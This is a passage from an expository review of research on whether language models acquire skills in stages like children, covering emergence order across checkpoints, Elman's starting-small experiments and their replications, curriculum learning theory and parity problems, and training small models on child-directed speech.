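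The test for parallel learning was fairly weak. Saxe's linear network would count as a parallel learner because every pattern starts growing immediately, even though the weak pattern barely grows until the strong one is nearly complete. Early gains can also be misleading. The GPT-2 models favoured plural verbs at the start of training, which raised their scores on sentences that needed a plural and lowered them on the rest, so some of the improvement in the first 300 steps was probably due to this bias rather than an emerging skill. The result is evidence against a strict sequence, but it doesn't show that the skills are independent.

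Nobody knows which kind of learning children do in this domain. Researchers can test a network every 100 training steps without affecting its training, but they have only a few recordings of a toddler.

### A similar order in larger models

Liu and colleagues looked for a shared order in much larger models and across a wider range of skills. They studied four families of openly released models, including Pythia and OLMo, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They tested each model on 91 small tasks at about 20 checkpoints, covering up to its first trillion tokens of training. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as copying a word, putting it in capitals or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both the *-ing* form and capital letters.

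A task counted as learned when a model first got 80 per cent of its answers right. Across 45 pairs of models, the orders in which the two models learned the tasks had an average correlation of 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Models first learned to copy and to work out what a pronoun refers to in simple cases. They then learned to change letter case, then word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally a long series of harder and combined tasks. Amber was trained mainly on ordinary prose and Crystal on data with a lot of computer code, but their orders still correlated at 0.87.

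The agreement depended on the fixed threshold. When the researchers instead used a fraction of each model's own best score, as Evanson and colleagues had, the correlations dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues think this is because a weak model can quickly get close to its own very low best score without being any good at the task. This explanation is reasonable and fits the odd results for simple sentences in the 2023 study. But it means that the shared order is an order of reaching competence, which doesn't show that the learning curves have the same shape.

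They also found signs of this order inside the models. For each task, they averaged the internal activity that accompanied correct answers. Tasks with similar activity tended to have similar learning curves, and the researchers could predict the curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions accounted for roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in most models. The errors grew when the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, which suggests that combining skills is partly a separate skill.

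### When a later skill really does depend on an earlier one

Liu and colleagues knew which simple tasks made up each combined task, so they could also check whether the simple tasks were prerequisites. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it came before one of the two components, and in 3, all involving the task of giving a word's first letter, it came before both. If the components were strict prerequisites, there should be no exceptions apart from measurement error. Some of the 22 exceptions may be measurement errors, because a model can fail a task given on its own that it would have handled as part of a longer one. Even so, the results show a strong tendency rather than the fixed sequence Piaget had in mind.

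To show that one skill depends on another, an experimenter has to remove the earlier skill and see whether the later one still appears. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, did this with arithmetic. They trained small networks of about 10 million weights on a million sums, each of four numbers below 1,000. People usually master the units column first and work leftwards, because each column may need a carry from the one to its right. The networks instead learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, tens and units. As training continued, their answers behaved like estimates whose typical error kept shrinking.

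The researchers then replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, so the networks could not learn it. After 400,000 steps, the networks still got most of the other digits wrong about 90 per cent of the time, as they would by guessing. So the networks needed to learn the thousands digit before they could learn the rest. This is much closer to a true stage sequence than anything in the grammar experiments, and the order is the reverse of the one people follow.

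Zhao and colleagues attribute the order to correlations in the data. The thousands digit would be easier to learn because a large hundreds digit in any one of the four numbers makes a large total more likely, so each number provides a clue by itself. The units digit of the total can't be predicted at all without the units digits of all four. The networks learned the digits in the same order even when the researchers had them write the answer backwards, units first, which should have favoured the human method. They learned more slowly overall in that format.

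Critics who complain that pretraining gives models adult abilities without the right foundation can find some support in this study. Zhao and colleagues argue that networks which learn parts of a skill in reverse or in parallel combine them badly, and then fail on problems that look slightly different from those in training. They report that larger models have the same weakness, and that letting a model write out its working doesn't remove it. But training networks to write answers backwards changed only the format and did not make them follow the human order, so the study doesn't show whether a network that did follow it would be less brittle.

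### School mathematics without a syllabus

Schools publish the order in which they teach mathematics, which provides a human sequence to compare with a model's. For *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates problems for 44 kindergarten to eighth-grade skills from the Common Core, the curriculum that most American states use. They then tested checkpoints of Pythia 12B, which has 12 billion weights.

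After 28,000 training steps, Pythia did best on a kindergarten skill, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, two first-grade skills, both word problems with numbers up to 20, were also among its best. But around the middle of training, it also became proficient at a sixth-grade skill, working out simple powers such as squares and cubes. We can learn little about the later grades from Pythia, because it ended training above 30 per cent accuracy on only 7 of the 44 skills.

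The finished models in the study had a similar pattern. Their average accuracy was close to 90 per cent from kindergarten to third grade and 38 per cent in eighth grade, but they did better on sixth-grade problems (78 per cent) than on fourth-grade (70) or fifth-grade ones (59). The researchers later extended the work to Olmo checkpoints. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), a post by the institute that develops Olmo, reports that the order in which skills appeared correlates with the school order, with simple arithmetic before algebra, although most of the training data came in a jumbled order. The post does not report the strength of the correlation.

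A school syllabus, which is not a theory of child development, puts addition before algebra partly because algebra requires addition, for a network as much as for a pupil. Small sums are probably also far more common on the web than simultaneous equations. For these two reasons, we would expect a model's learning order to agree with the syllabus even if the model were like a child in no other way.

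Mishra and colleagues also found that models which solved a problem often failed a simple follow-up. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024, answered 90 per cent of one set of fraction problems correctly, but its score fell to 61 per cent when it also had to answer follow-ups that changed a number or added another fraction. Outsiders can't check the order in which GPT-4o learned arithmetic. If it was roughly the order seen in Pythia and Olmo, following something like the school sequence did not prevent these failures.

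### Grammar that never settles

Average curves make learning look more orderly than it is. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, plotted a separate curve for each of the 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP and sorted the curves by shape. They used four very small models that they trained themselves on 10 or 100 million tokens, and six Pythia models trained on 300 billion.

| Shape of the curve | Four small models | Six Pythia models |
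|---|---|---|
| Fast early gain, then level | 33% | 46% |
| Slow start, rapid rise, then level | 12% | 13% |
| Dip, then recovery | 12% | 4% |
| Roughly flat throughout | 15% | 15% |
| Never settles, or gets worse | 27% | 22% |

Only the second row looks much like the arrival of a new stage. The third has a well-known counterpart in children, who often say "went" correctly at first, switch to "goed" when they pick up the regular rule, and later return to "went". The last row is the hardest to reconcile with any account of development by stages. On more than a fifth of the curves, the model either wavered to the end or finished worse than it had been earlier. In a few cases even the larger models ended up preferring the ungrammatical sentence.

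Bunzeck and Zarrieß assigned the shapes partly by eye, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Chance could also explain some of the wavering, but probably not all of it, because they cite an earlier study in which some grammar skills deteriorated consistently across different starting weights. In larger models, the share of unruly curves fell to about 15 to 20 per cent. In Piaget's theory, a child who has reached a stage should not fall back, but a language model can lose a grammatical distinction while its overall prediction of text keeps improving. This is possible because training rewards only the overall prediction.

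### Where the resemblance to children ends

If models went through childlike stages, a half-trained or deliberately limited model should produce language somewhat like a child's. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* tested this by restricting GPT-2 in ways meant to imitate a child's limits, with fewer layers, a narrower network, a shorter context window, or fewer training steps. It compared the output with children's speech, including children's typical errors of grammar and meaning. None of the variants produced childlike language.

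The variant with fewer training steps matters most because every model passes through that condition during training. Even the adopted preschoolers, who had older brains and already knew a first language, began English much as infants do. GPT-2 has neither advantage, and it begins differently. It may learn simple sentences before relative clauses, as children do, but the imperfect English it produces while learning is of a different kind from theirs.

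Models and children also learn words in different orders. Fyshe reports that models master words such as "on" and "his" before the words babies start with. We would expect this from the linear network, because the strength of a pattern depends on how often it occurs in the data, and these words occur constantly. Children hear them constantly too, but rarely start with them. They can learn "mommy" early because they can see their mother and want her to come. A network trained only on text lacks these influences on which words it learns first, and training it on children's books first would not supply them.

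## When does starting small or simple help a neural network?

Networks learn in an order of their own even when the training data is shuffled, so a curriculum is useful only if it produces a result that shuffled data would not. The best-known evidence that a curriculum can do this comes from a tiny network that learned an artificial language in the early 1990s. Other researchers later failed to reproduce the result, and their work helps show which tasks depend on the order of training.

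### Elman's network

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a miniature version of English. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and feeds its internal activity back in with the next word, which gives it a memory of the sentence so far. Verbs in the language had to agree with their subjects, some verbs needed an object and others could not take one, and nouns could have relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls".

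The network failed on the full language, even on sentences it had trained on. Its mistakes were inconsistent. After "The boys who the girl", it might wrongly predict the plural verb "chase" for the girl, the nearest noun, but then correctly predict a plural verb for the boys at the start of the sentence.

Elman then split the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first phase had only simple sentences. The share with relative clauses rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase, until every sentence had at least one. The network went through each phase's sentences five times before moving to the next phase. This time it learned the language and could handle new sentences. The cosine between its predicted probabilities and those in the data averaged 0.852, where 1 would be a perfect match. Elman got both outcomes again with different starting weights and several network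 designs.

Children hear every construction from the beginning, so in a second simulation he used the full language throughout and restricted the network's memory instead. In the first phase he wiped the fed-back activity after every third or fourth word. He lengthened the interval to four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and finally stopped wiping the activity. The first phase took twelve passes through the data instead of five, but the network ended up as good as the one trained on staged sentences.

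The first simulation tests the order of the text, claim (b), and the second tests a learner that matures, claim (c). The first is a flawed test of order because the staged network also had an easier mixture of sentences. In an earlier report of the work, three quarters of the sentences in the full corpus were complex, compared with an average of half across the five phases. The second simulation, the memory experiment, avoids this problem.

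Elman gave the same explanation for both successes. A memory of three or four words breaks a long sentence into fragments, so the only complete sentences the network can use are short ones. With either method, the network first learns about word classes, number and types of verb from sentences without long-distance dependencies, and later learning builds on that. The network trained on the full language from the start found a partial solution that worked fairly often, but its internal activity did not clearly separate singular from plural or main clauses from embedded ones.

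It may also have been unable to leave that partial solution. Each unit in Elman's network passed its total input x through the function

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and the correction to a weight was proportional to the slope of this function. The slope is 0.25 at x = 0 but only 0.0066 at x = 5, so the same error changes the weight about 38 times less. Weights start near zero and grow during training, which pushes units towards the flat ends of the curve. What a network learns early, right or wrong, becomes hard to undo. This would produce something like a critical period without any maturation. It applies less well to current language models, which use a different error measure that avoids the problem at the output, and usually different functions inside.

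Elman linked his result to the psychologist Elissa Newport's "less is more" hypothesis, which says that children learn languages better than adults partly because they can hold less in mind. A learner has to work out which parts of a word carry which parts of its meaning. Two parts can pair with two meanings in two ways, but six parts can pair with six meanings in 720, so a child who takes in fewer parts has far fewer possibilities to consider. Newport's evidence was that late learners tend to use whole forms as fixed units, often in the wrong place, while young children more often leave parts out. The adopted preschoolers' fast start in English doesn't count against the hypothesis, which concerns how well people eventually know a language.

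### Rohde and Plaut's attempt to repeat it

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, built nearly the same network as Elman's and found that starting with simple sentences usually made it worse. They thought Elman's language was unrealistic because any noun could go with any verb of the right type. In theirs, only dogs could bark, and people could walk dogs but not the reverse. In five versions of the language, these restrictions applied between a relative clause and the noun it described in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases. A sixth version, like Elman's, had no restrictions at all.

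Rohde and Plaut trained 20 networks in each of the 12 conditions and compared the best 16. One group trained from the start on the hardest mixture, with 75 per cent complex sentences. The other worked up to it through mixtures with 0, 25 and 50 per cent. The staged networks did not do better in any condition, and overall they did significantly worse. Their disadvantage grew as more of the relative clauses followed the restrictions on meaning. The networks that started with the full mixture also learned the task, making nearly perfect predictions for sentences with one relative clause and quite good ones for sentences with two. Neither group got much practice on sentences with three or four.

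The two teams also trained their networks differently:

| Setting | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | between −0.001 and 0.001 | between −1 and 1 |
| Size of weight changes (learning rate) | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum (carrying over part of the last change) | none | 0.9 |
| Error measure | squared error | divergence from the actual next word |

Elman's network may have seemed to fail only because its tiny starting weights made it learn slowly. In Saxe and colleagues' two-layer linear network, reducing the starting weight in each layer from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the time needed to learn half of a pattern of strength 1.

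To test the effect of Elman's settings, Rohde and Plaut trained networks with values close to his on the version without meaning. The average error was 0.088 for networks that started with the full mixture and 0.107 for the staged ones, compared with 0.0042 under Rohde and Plaut's own settings. Elman's settings therefore raised the error about twentyfold, which could explain why his network struggled with the full language. They don't explain why staging helped his network, because staging still increased the error in this rerun.

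Rohde and Plaut argue that recurrent networks don't need simplified input because they learn links between neighbouring words first and build up to longer ones anyway. Meaning helps them learn the longer links. If a relative clause contains "barks", the noun before it must be a dog, so the clause gives the network clues to a noun it might otherwise lose. A network that trains only on simple sentences can also learn to represent them in ways it has to change when relative clauses are added.

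Rohde and Plaut did find one case in which starting small helped. They removed every dependency between main and relative clauses, including number agreement, and made every sentence in the final corpus complex. The staged networks then had an average error of 0.064, against 0.105 for the others. Rohde and Plaut also accept that simple input may be necessary for tasks in which a network must remember something through a long stretch of input that gives no clue to it. They think ordinary language rarely has such stretches.

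The 1997 experiments did not test limited memory directly. Rohde and Plaut concluded in a longer 1999 article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, that neither simplified input nor limited memory is necessary for learning, and that both hinder it as the language becomes more like English.

### A growing memory in a modern network

That conclusion was about recurrent networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not have this kind of fading memory, because they can compare each word directly with every earlier word in the passage. Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, gave a small transformer a memory limit that loosened during training, and its grammar improved.

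A transformer calculates a score for each earlier word, which determines how much attention the word gets. Mita and colleagues subtracted a penalty of m for every position of distance and reduced m after each pass through the data:

mₜ = m₀rᵗ, with m₀ = 1 and r = 0.6

Attention depends on the exponential of the score. In the first pass, a word ten positions back lost 10 points, so it got about 1/22,000 of the attention it would have got without the penalty. By the tenth pass, m was about 0.01, and the same word lost only about a tenth of its attention. The researchers chose this curve because human working memory grows quickly in early childhood and more slowly towards adulthood.

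Mita and colleagues trained a GPT-2 cut down to four layers on 5 million words of child-directed speech, and separately on 500,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They then tested the models on Zorro, a minimal-pair test on which guessing scores 50 per cent. For comparison, they trained models with no memory limit, a fixed limit, a limit that loosened at a steady rate, and a reversed schedule in which memory shrank. The table shows the average scores they reported.

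| Memory during training | Child-directed speech | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Fixed limit | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Grows at a steady rate | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Grows quickly, then slowly | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Shrinks | 56.5% | 52.9% |

The score of 54.7 for the unrestricted Wikipedia model may be an error, because its scores in the test's 13 categories average 52.8. Correcting it would widen the gap.

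Growing the memory limit clearly mattered more than having one, since a fixed limit did almost nothing. The shape of the growth seems to have mattered little, as the curve modelled on human memory beat steady growth by about half a point, over only three seeds. As in Elman's simulation, the restricted model learned more slowly at first. After one pass, the models with more memory were ahead.

The average combines large changes in both directions. On child-directed speech, the growing limit raised accuracy from 70.8 to 95.2 per cent on case (such as "he" and "him") and from 53.9 to 85.0 per cent on words such as "any" that need a suitable context. But accuracy on ellipsis, where the reader must supply missing words from earlier in the sentence, fell from 73.3 to 43.1 per cent, which is below chance. Mita and colleagues suggest that ellipsis requires a long memory from the start. All the models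 scored about 50 per cent on the three kinds of agreement, so the growing limit did not help with the subject–verb agreement that Elman studied.

On child-directed speech, the model trained on the reversed schedule scored within 0.2 points of the unrestricted model in every category, including ellipsis, even though its memory was most limited at the end of training. Early training may have already fixed what these models learned, which would fit Elman's account of networks that become rigid, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

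The Wikipedia result suggests that the gain doesn't depend on simple text. The researchers also trained models on Wikipedia sentences of different lengths. The growing memory limit made no real difference with sentences of 5 to 10 words, which a short memory can nearly hold. It raised accuracy from 47.0 to 58.7 per cent with sentences of 11 to 50 words, but by only two to four points with longer ones. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) also found that a memory limit helped transformers learn language but made them worse at predicting how long people take to read words.

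This gives some support to claim (c), but the models and datasets were very small. Mita and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would make large language models more efficient.

### Curriculum learning, and why order sometimes can't matter

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the idea of staged input a general form in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). Suppose that P(z) is the share of example z in the final training data. At time t, a curriculum presents it with a probability proportional to

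Wₜ(z)P(z)

where the weight Wₜ(z) lies between 0 and 1. Easy examples have high weights at the start. The weights of the others rise over time, so the data become more varied, until every weight is 1 and the network is training on the full mixture. Elman's syllabus doesn't quite fit this definition, because his last phase contained no simple sentences at all.

Bengio and colleagues compared a curriculum to continuation methods in mathematics. These methods look for the lowest point of a rugged landscape by smoothing it into a single broad valley, finding the bottom, and then gradually restoring the details while staying at the bottom. In a curriculum, the easy examples are supposed to supply the smooth version.

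Starting small or simple can improve the final model only if the loss has more than one place where training can settle. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum. For example, if a model has one weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², gradient descent with small enough steps reaches w = 3 whether it starts from −10 or 50. Training on easy examples first can change the starting point for the full data, and so the time training takes, but the final model will be the same if training ends with the full data and continues until the weights settle.

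Even the simplest network with two layers has a loss that isn't convex. If it has one weight in each layer and has to learn to multiply its input by 4, its loss is proportional to (4 − w₁w₂)². This expression is zero at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) but 16 halfway between them, at (0, 0), and a convex loss can't rise between two minima. The starting point determines which minimum the network reaches, so earlier training can too. All the minima in this example compute the same function, but larger networks can also get stuck at settings that compute different functions, as Elman's did. The order of training can therefore make a lasting difference in a deep network, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will.

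Developers also rarely train a large language model until its weights stop changing, so the most recent text might affect it more than earlier text, even if its loss were convex. Missing foundations would not be the cause of such an effect.

### The parity problem

Training order can matter a great deal for parity problems because the network has to find which inputs determine the label. Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. With 100 inputs, there are 161,700 possible sets of three. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) explains that finding the right set is the main difficulty.

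Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and each input is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Knowing one input, or even two, doesn't help predict the label. If x₁ is +1, for example, the label is still +1 half the time, because x₂x₃ is. Gradient descent works by following partial improvements, and here there are almost none.

Now suppose that the inputs are independent but biased, with mean m. At m = 0.5, each input is +1 three quarters of the time. The covariance of an input with the label y measures how far the two vary together. For a relevant input,

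cov(xᵢ, y) = E[xᵢy] − E[xᵢ]E[y] = mᵏ⁻¹ − m · mᵏ = mᵏ⁻¹(1 − m²)

where E means the average. The first term is mᵏ⁻¹ because xᵢ² is always 1, so multiplying y by xᵢ removes xᵢ from the product and leaves k − 1 inputs. An irrelevant input is independent of the label, so its covariance is 0.

| Mean of the inputs | Covariance, k = 3 | Covariance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.0015 |
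| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.074 |

For k = 3 and m = 0.5, a thousand examples make the relevant inputs stand out clearly, because chance typically produces covariances of only about 0.03. For k = 10, the inputs must be much more biased to give a useful signal.

A network can therefore train first on biased examples, increase its weights on the inputs that matter, and then move to unbiased examples, where it only has to learn what to do with those few inputs. It still needs the unbiased examples to learn the exact rule. With m = 0.9 and k = 3, a network that always answers +1 is right on 86 per cent of biased examples, so training on those alone does little to push it toward the rule.

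Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, proved a result of this kind for order alone. Their data are a fixed mixture of sparse inputs, which are strongly biased, and dense ones, which are not. For some parities with large k, a two-layer network that trains on the sparse examples first learns the rule in fewer steps than any fully connected network, however wide or deep, would need on the shuffled mixture. This is the clearest support for claim (b) in principle, because both networks draw on the same distribution of examples. However, the theorem only concerns the number of steps, so the shuffled network might catch up with more training. In the paper's experiments, a transformer benefited less from the curriculum than the other networks did.

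In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel consider a different case, in which the final task uses only unbiased inputs. The curriculum adds biased examples that the final task would never supply, so it succeeds partly because of what those examples contain. They also prove that certain curricula with a limited number of steps cannot teach a class of functions called Hamming mixtures, though they suspect that a continuously changing curriculum could.

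Starting simple can also go wrong on the same kind of problem. Elman describes a network learning exclusive-or, the smallest parity problem, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the experimenter withholds the case in which both inputs are 1, the network usually learns that the answer is 1 whenever either input is, which fits the other three cases. When the fourth case arrives late in training, the network can no longer adjust to it. Biased inputs avoid this problem because they make some combinations rare without removing them. With k = 3 and m = 0.5, all three relevant inputs are −1 in one example out of 64, which is enough to count against a rule that ignores that case.

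Another way to make parity easier is to include the intermediate steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) starts with sequences that contain the inputs and intermediate results, and trains the model to predict each result in turn. It then removes the intermediate results one at a time, starting with the first, aiming for the model to eventually give the answer directly. This curriculum also changes the content of the training data, since the intermediate results contain information about the rule that the bare examples don't.

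### Short training, noisy labels and large networks

Parity is an extreme case because, with unbiased inputs, the parts of the answer are useless until the network has all of them. Most data give partial clues from the start. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 image classifiers with many orderings of the training examples. Curricula did not help in standard training, but going from easy to hard examples helped when training time was short or some labels were wrong.

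Both exceptions make sense if a curriculum mainly affects which examples a network spends its training time on. When that time is short, the network may learn less from hard examples than from easy ones. Mislabelled pictures are also likely to count as hard, because their labels don't match what they show, so a curriculum would postpone many of them. The network would benefit from seeing less misleading data early on, even if no skill it learned was a foundation for another.

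The main result, that order doesn't matter, may not apply to language models, because pretraining resembles the exceptions in some ways. Web text is noisy, and a model trains on most of it only once. Wu and colleagues warn against generalising to tasks and training regimes unlike theirs, and other researchers have since tested order directly on large collections of text.

The size of a network may also matter. In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024), Mannelli and colleagues trained a two-layer network with only four hidden units on a noisy task similar to exclusive-or. A tenth of the examples were easy. Showing the network these first led to faster learning and a lower final error than random order when the noise was moderate, but no longer helped when the noise was high.

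The starting weights explain much of this benefit. Each hidden unit begins by responding to a random direction in the data. Training can improve that direction if it is roughly right, and easy examples widen the range of starting directions that are good enough. A larger network needs this help less because it has more units, so at least some are likely to start out well. If each unit has a one in ten chance of starting out well, a network with four units has a 34 per cent chance of having at least one good unit, and a network with fifty has a chance of more than 99 per cent. The researchers found that making a network much larger than its task requires can limit the benefit of a curriculum.

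That seems to conflict with the parity theorem, in which extra width or depth cannot make up for the missing curriculum. The difference is probably how unlikely a lucky start is. Among 100 inputs there are only 4,950 pairs, so a wide network could start with units that happen to favour the right one, but there are about 17 trillion sets of ten. A curriculum should therefore matter most where a network has to find a rare combination and finding part of it does not reduce the error.

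It isn't obvious how this theory applies to large language models. They have billions of weights but train on trillions of words, so they may not be large relative to their task. The theory gives a reason to doubt that benefits seen in tiny networks will persist in bigger ones, but it doesn't predict how much of the benefit will remain.

### Kindergarten for recurrent networks

Neuroscience offers a more favourable case. Animal trainers usually teach the parts of a task before the whole, which psychologists call shaping. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) analyses this mathematically for agents that learn from rewards. An agent that practises the component tasks before the combined task learns faster and copes better with noise than one that trains on the combined task from the beginning. This may be because chance successes are much rarer on the combined task. If an untrained agent gets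 each of five parts right one time in ten, it earns a reward once in ten attempts when practising a single part, but only once in 100,000 when it must get all five right.

Cristina Savin's group at New York University used the same idea to train recurrent networks on a task that rats had already learned. They called the method kindergarten curriculum learning in *Compositional pretraining improves computational efficiency and matches animal behaviour on complex tasks* (David Hocker, Christine Constantinople and Savin, 2025). On each trial, a rat hears a sound that indicates how much water is on offer. The water comes after an unpredictable delay, if it comes at all, and the rat can wait or give up and start a new trial. Offers are generous during some long runs of trials and poor during others, but the rat isn't told which kind of run it is in. It has to infer this from past trials, because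 it should give up on a medium-sized offer sooner when offers are generous.

The researchers first trained networks on separate, simpler tasks that exercised the computations the wagering task requires, rather than on easier versions of the wager. These networks learned the full task much better than networks without this preparation. They were also more likely to infer the hidden state of the environment over many trials, as the rats did, a strategy that more conventional training failed to produce. The researchers traced the benefit to slow patterns of internal activity, which networks developed during the simpler tasks and then used to carry information from one trial to the next.

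Early practice changed the networks' final strategy as well as how fast they learned, which resembles what critics of shuffled pretraining hope for. But the practice consisted of extra exercises, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The researchers also knew what the full task required, so they could design an exercise for each part. Nobody has a comparable breakdown of predicting web text, except in limited areas such as arithmetic.

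The wagering task gives a network little guidance, because rewards come late or never and a single trial doesn't indicate what kind of run it belongs to. The task resembles those for which Rohde and Plaut thought simple input might be necessary. A language model, by contrast, is corrected at every token, and the words around a gap usually contain some clue to what is missing. The simple text in the shuffled mixture also gives it much of the practice that the recurrent networks needed kindergarten training to get.

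## Do small language models learn better from a child's input in a child's order?

Researchers have trained small language models on the speech that children hear, changing only its order. The order in which children hear it gave no measurable advantage. One reason may be forgetting, because a model trained in that order seems to need constant repetition of the earlier speech.

### The same conversations in three orders

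In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), Feng, Goodman and Frank tried to explain why children need so much less language than models do. Children may hear unusually good training material, which starts simple and gets harder at the right pace, or they may get more out of the same material. The researchers used a method they call controlled rearing, which changes only the model's training data.

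Their main data came from the English part of CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. The English part has about 29 million words, counting speaker labels and other notes, from roughly 11,000 conversations. The researchers kept the children's words because the adults' half of a conversation makes little sense without them. CHILDES also records the child's age in each conversation, often almost to the day.

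Feng and colleagues arranged the conversations from the youngest child to the oldest, from the oldest to the youngest, or at random. They divided each arrangement into five buckets of about equal size. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on the first bucket ten times, then on the second ten times, and so on, without returning to earlier buckets. This was a compromise between a child's experience, in which each conversation is heard once, and standard training, which goes through the entire collection repeatedly.

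CHILDES covers a narrow range of ages, so the researchers had GPT-4 write a second dataset, TinyDialogues, of about 29 million words. Each conversation involves a child of 2, 5, 10 or 15, and GPT-4 started it from words that children of that age know. The four ages served as the buckets.

The researchers tested grammar with Zorro, the minimal-pair test that Mita and colleagues also used. They tested meaning by measuring how well the models' word-similarity scores agreed with people's ratings, with 1 being perfect agreement. The table shows averages over three seeds, with standard deviations for grammar.

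| Training data | Order | Grammar | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Youngest first | 75.6% ± 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Real conversations | Oldest first | 77.6% ± 1.3 | 0.20 |
| Real conversations | Random | 76.9% ± 1.1 | 0.19 |
| TinyDialogues | Youngest first | 78.2% ± 0.1 | 0.32 |
| TinyDialogues | Oldest first | 77.7% ± 0.2 | 0.32 |
| TinyDialogues | Random | 79.5% ± 2.1 | 0.34 |

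On the real conversations, models trained in the child's order scored lowest on grammar, but the differences between orders are small compared with the variation between seeds. A rough calculation from that variation puts the effect of the child's order, compared with random order, between a loss of nearly four points and a gain of just over one. A slight benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. Feng and colleagues call the effect negligible.

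They also tried RoBERTa, a model of about the same size that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. It scored barely above chance when trained bucket by bucket, whatever the order, and the researchers rightly drew no conclusions from those results. The evidence on age order therefore comes only from GPT-2.

### What mattered more than the children's ages

Order within a conversation seemed to matter somewhat more. Feng and colleagues shuffled the utterances inside each conversation and trained GPT-2 in the standard way. With the real conversations of CHILDES, the grammar score fell from 78.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the word-similarity score fell more noticeably. With the synthetic conversations of TinyDialogues, the scores hardly changed (78.5 to 78.4 per cent on grammar). The average utterance has about four words in CHILDES and 13 in TinyDialogues, so a model trained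 on CHILDES probably relies more on the surrounding utterances to learn what a word means. The drop in grammar is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers dismiss a gap twice as large between the two age orders. Their conclusion about order within conversations depends mainly on word similarity.

The source of the text made a clearer difference. With standard training on equal amounts of text, GPT-2 scored 78.3 per cent on grammar after real child-directed conversations, 78.2 after Wikipedia, 81.0 after film and television subtitles, and 82.9 after a mixture of sources designed to resemble what a child of about ten has encountered. On word similarity, the real conversations gave the lowest score, 0.24, compared with 0.42 for both the mixture and TinyDialogues. RoBERTa scored 58.4 per cent on grammar after the real conversations and 78.5 after TinyDialogues.

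These results count against a strong form of claim (a), that models suffer because they lack childhood material. Replacing varied text with child-directed speech made small models worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that the transcripts are too uniform and contain hesitations and garbled words. TinyDialogues has an advantage over the speech a child hears at home, because GPT-4 wrote it after training on an enormous amount of text, and some of what GPT-4 learned is bound to show in its sentences. A small amount of child-directed speech may still help as part of a mixture, and the best mixture contained some.

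The researchers conclude that children's efficiency comes from how they learn more than from the language they are given. The experiment supports this only by elimination, and it has several limits:

- About 90 per cent of the CHILDES data comes from conversations with children aged two to five. "Youngest first" therefore mostly means toddlers before preschoolers, and adults use fairly simple language with both. TinyDialogues covers a wider range, but only as GPT-4 imagines it.
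- The tests cover grammar that children acquire early. Feng and colleagues think this makes the shortage of older children less of a problem, but it also means that a benefit for reasoning or for understanding long texts would not have appeared.
- All three orders used repeated buckets. The random order was therefore not the usual kind of shuffled training, in which every pass covers all the data.

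Vision may also differ from language here. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sheybani and colleagues, who trained models on visual data from infants and got better results from the developmental order than from the reverse. What infants see changes a great deal as they learn to sit, crawl and walk, perhaps more than household conversation changes between the ages of two and five.

### Curricula in the BabyLM challenge

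A single team might have chosen the wrong curriculum. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train the best language model on roughly as many words as a child hears, gave many teams a reason to look for a better curriculum. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) analyse the first round, held in 2023, in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*.

The organisers supplied two collections, one of about 100 million words and a smaller sample of about 10 million. Transcribed or scripted speech made up 56 per cent of the text, and about 40 per cent was intended or suitable for children. Only 5 per cent was child-directed speech, because fewer than 10 million words of it were available as transcripts. Teams could train on the text as many times as they liked.

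The challenge drew 31 papers and 162 models. The most popular idea was ordering the data, which 13 teams tried in some form. Some ranked sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity, or how poorly another model predicted them. Some sorted whole sources by difficulty. Others left the sentences alone and gradually enlarged the vocabulary or made the training task harder. Most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement across the tests.

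CLIMB, by Martinez and colleagues, was the most informative entry because it compared models trained with several kinds of curriculum to carefully matched models trained without one. No curriculum produced widespread gains, and the organisers gave the paper an award for a compelling negative result. Comparing scores between teams reveals much less about curricula, because the teams also differed in their networks, settings and amount of training.

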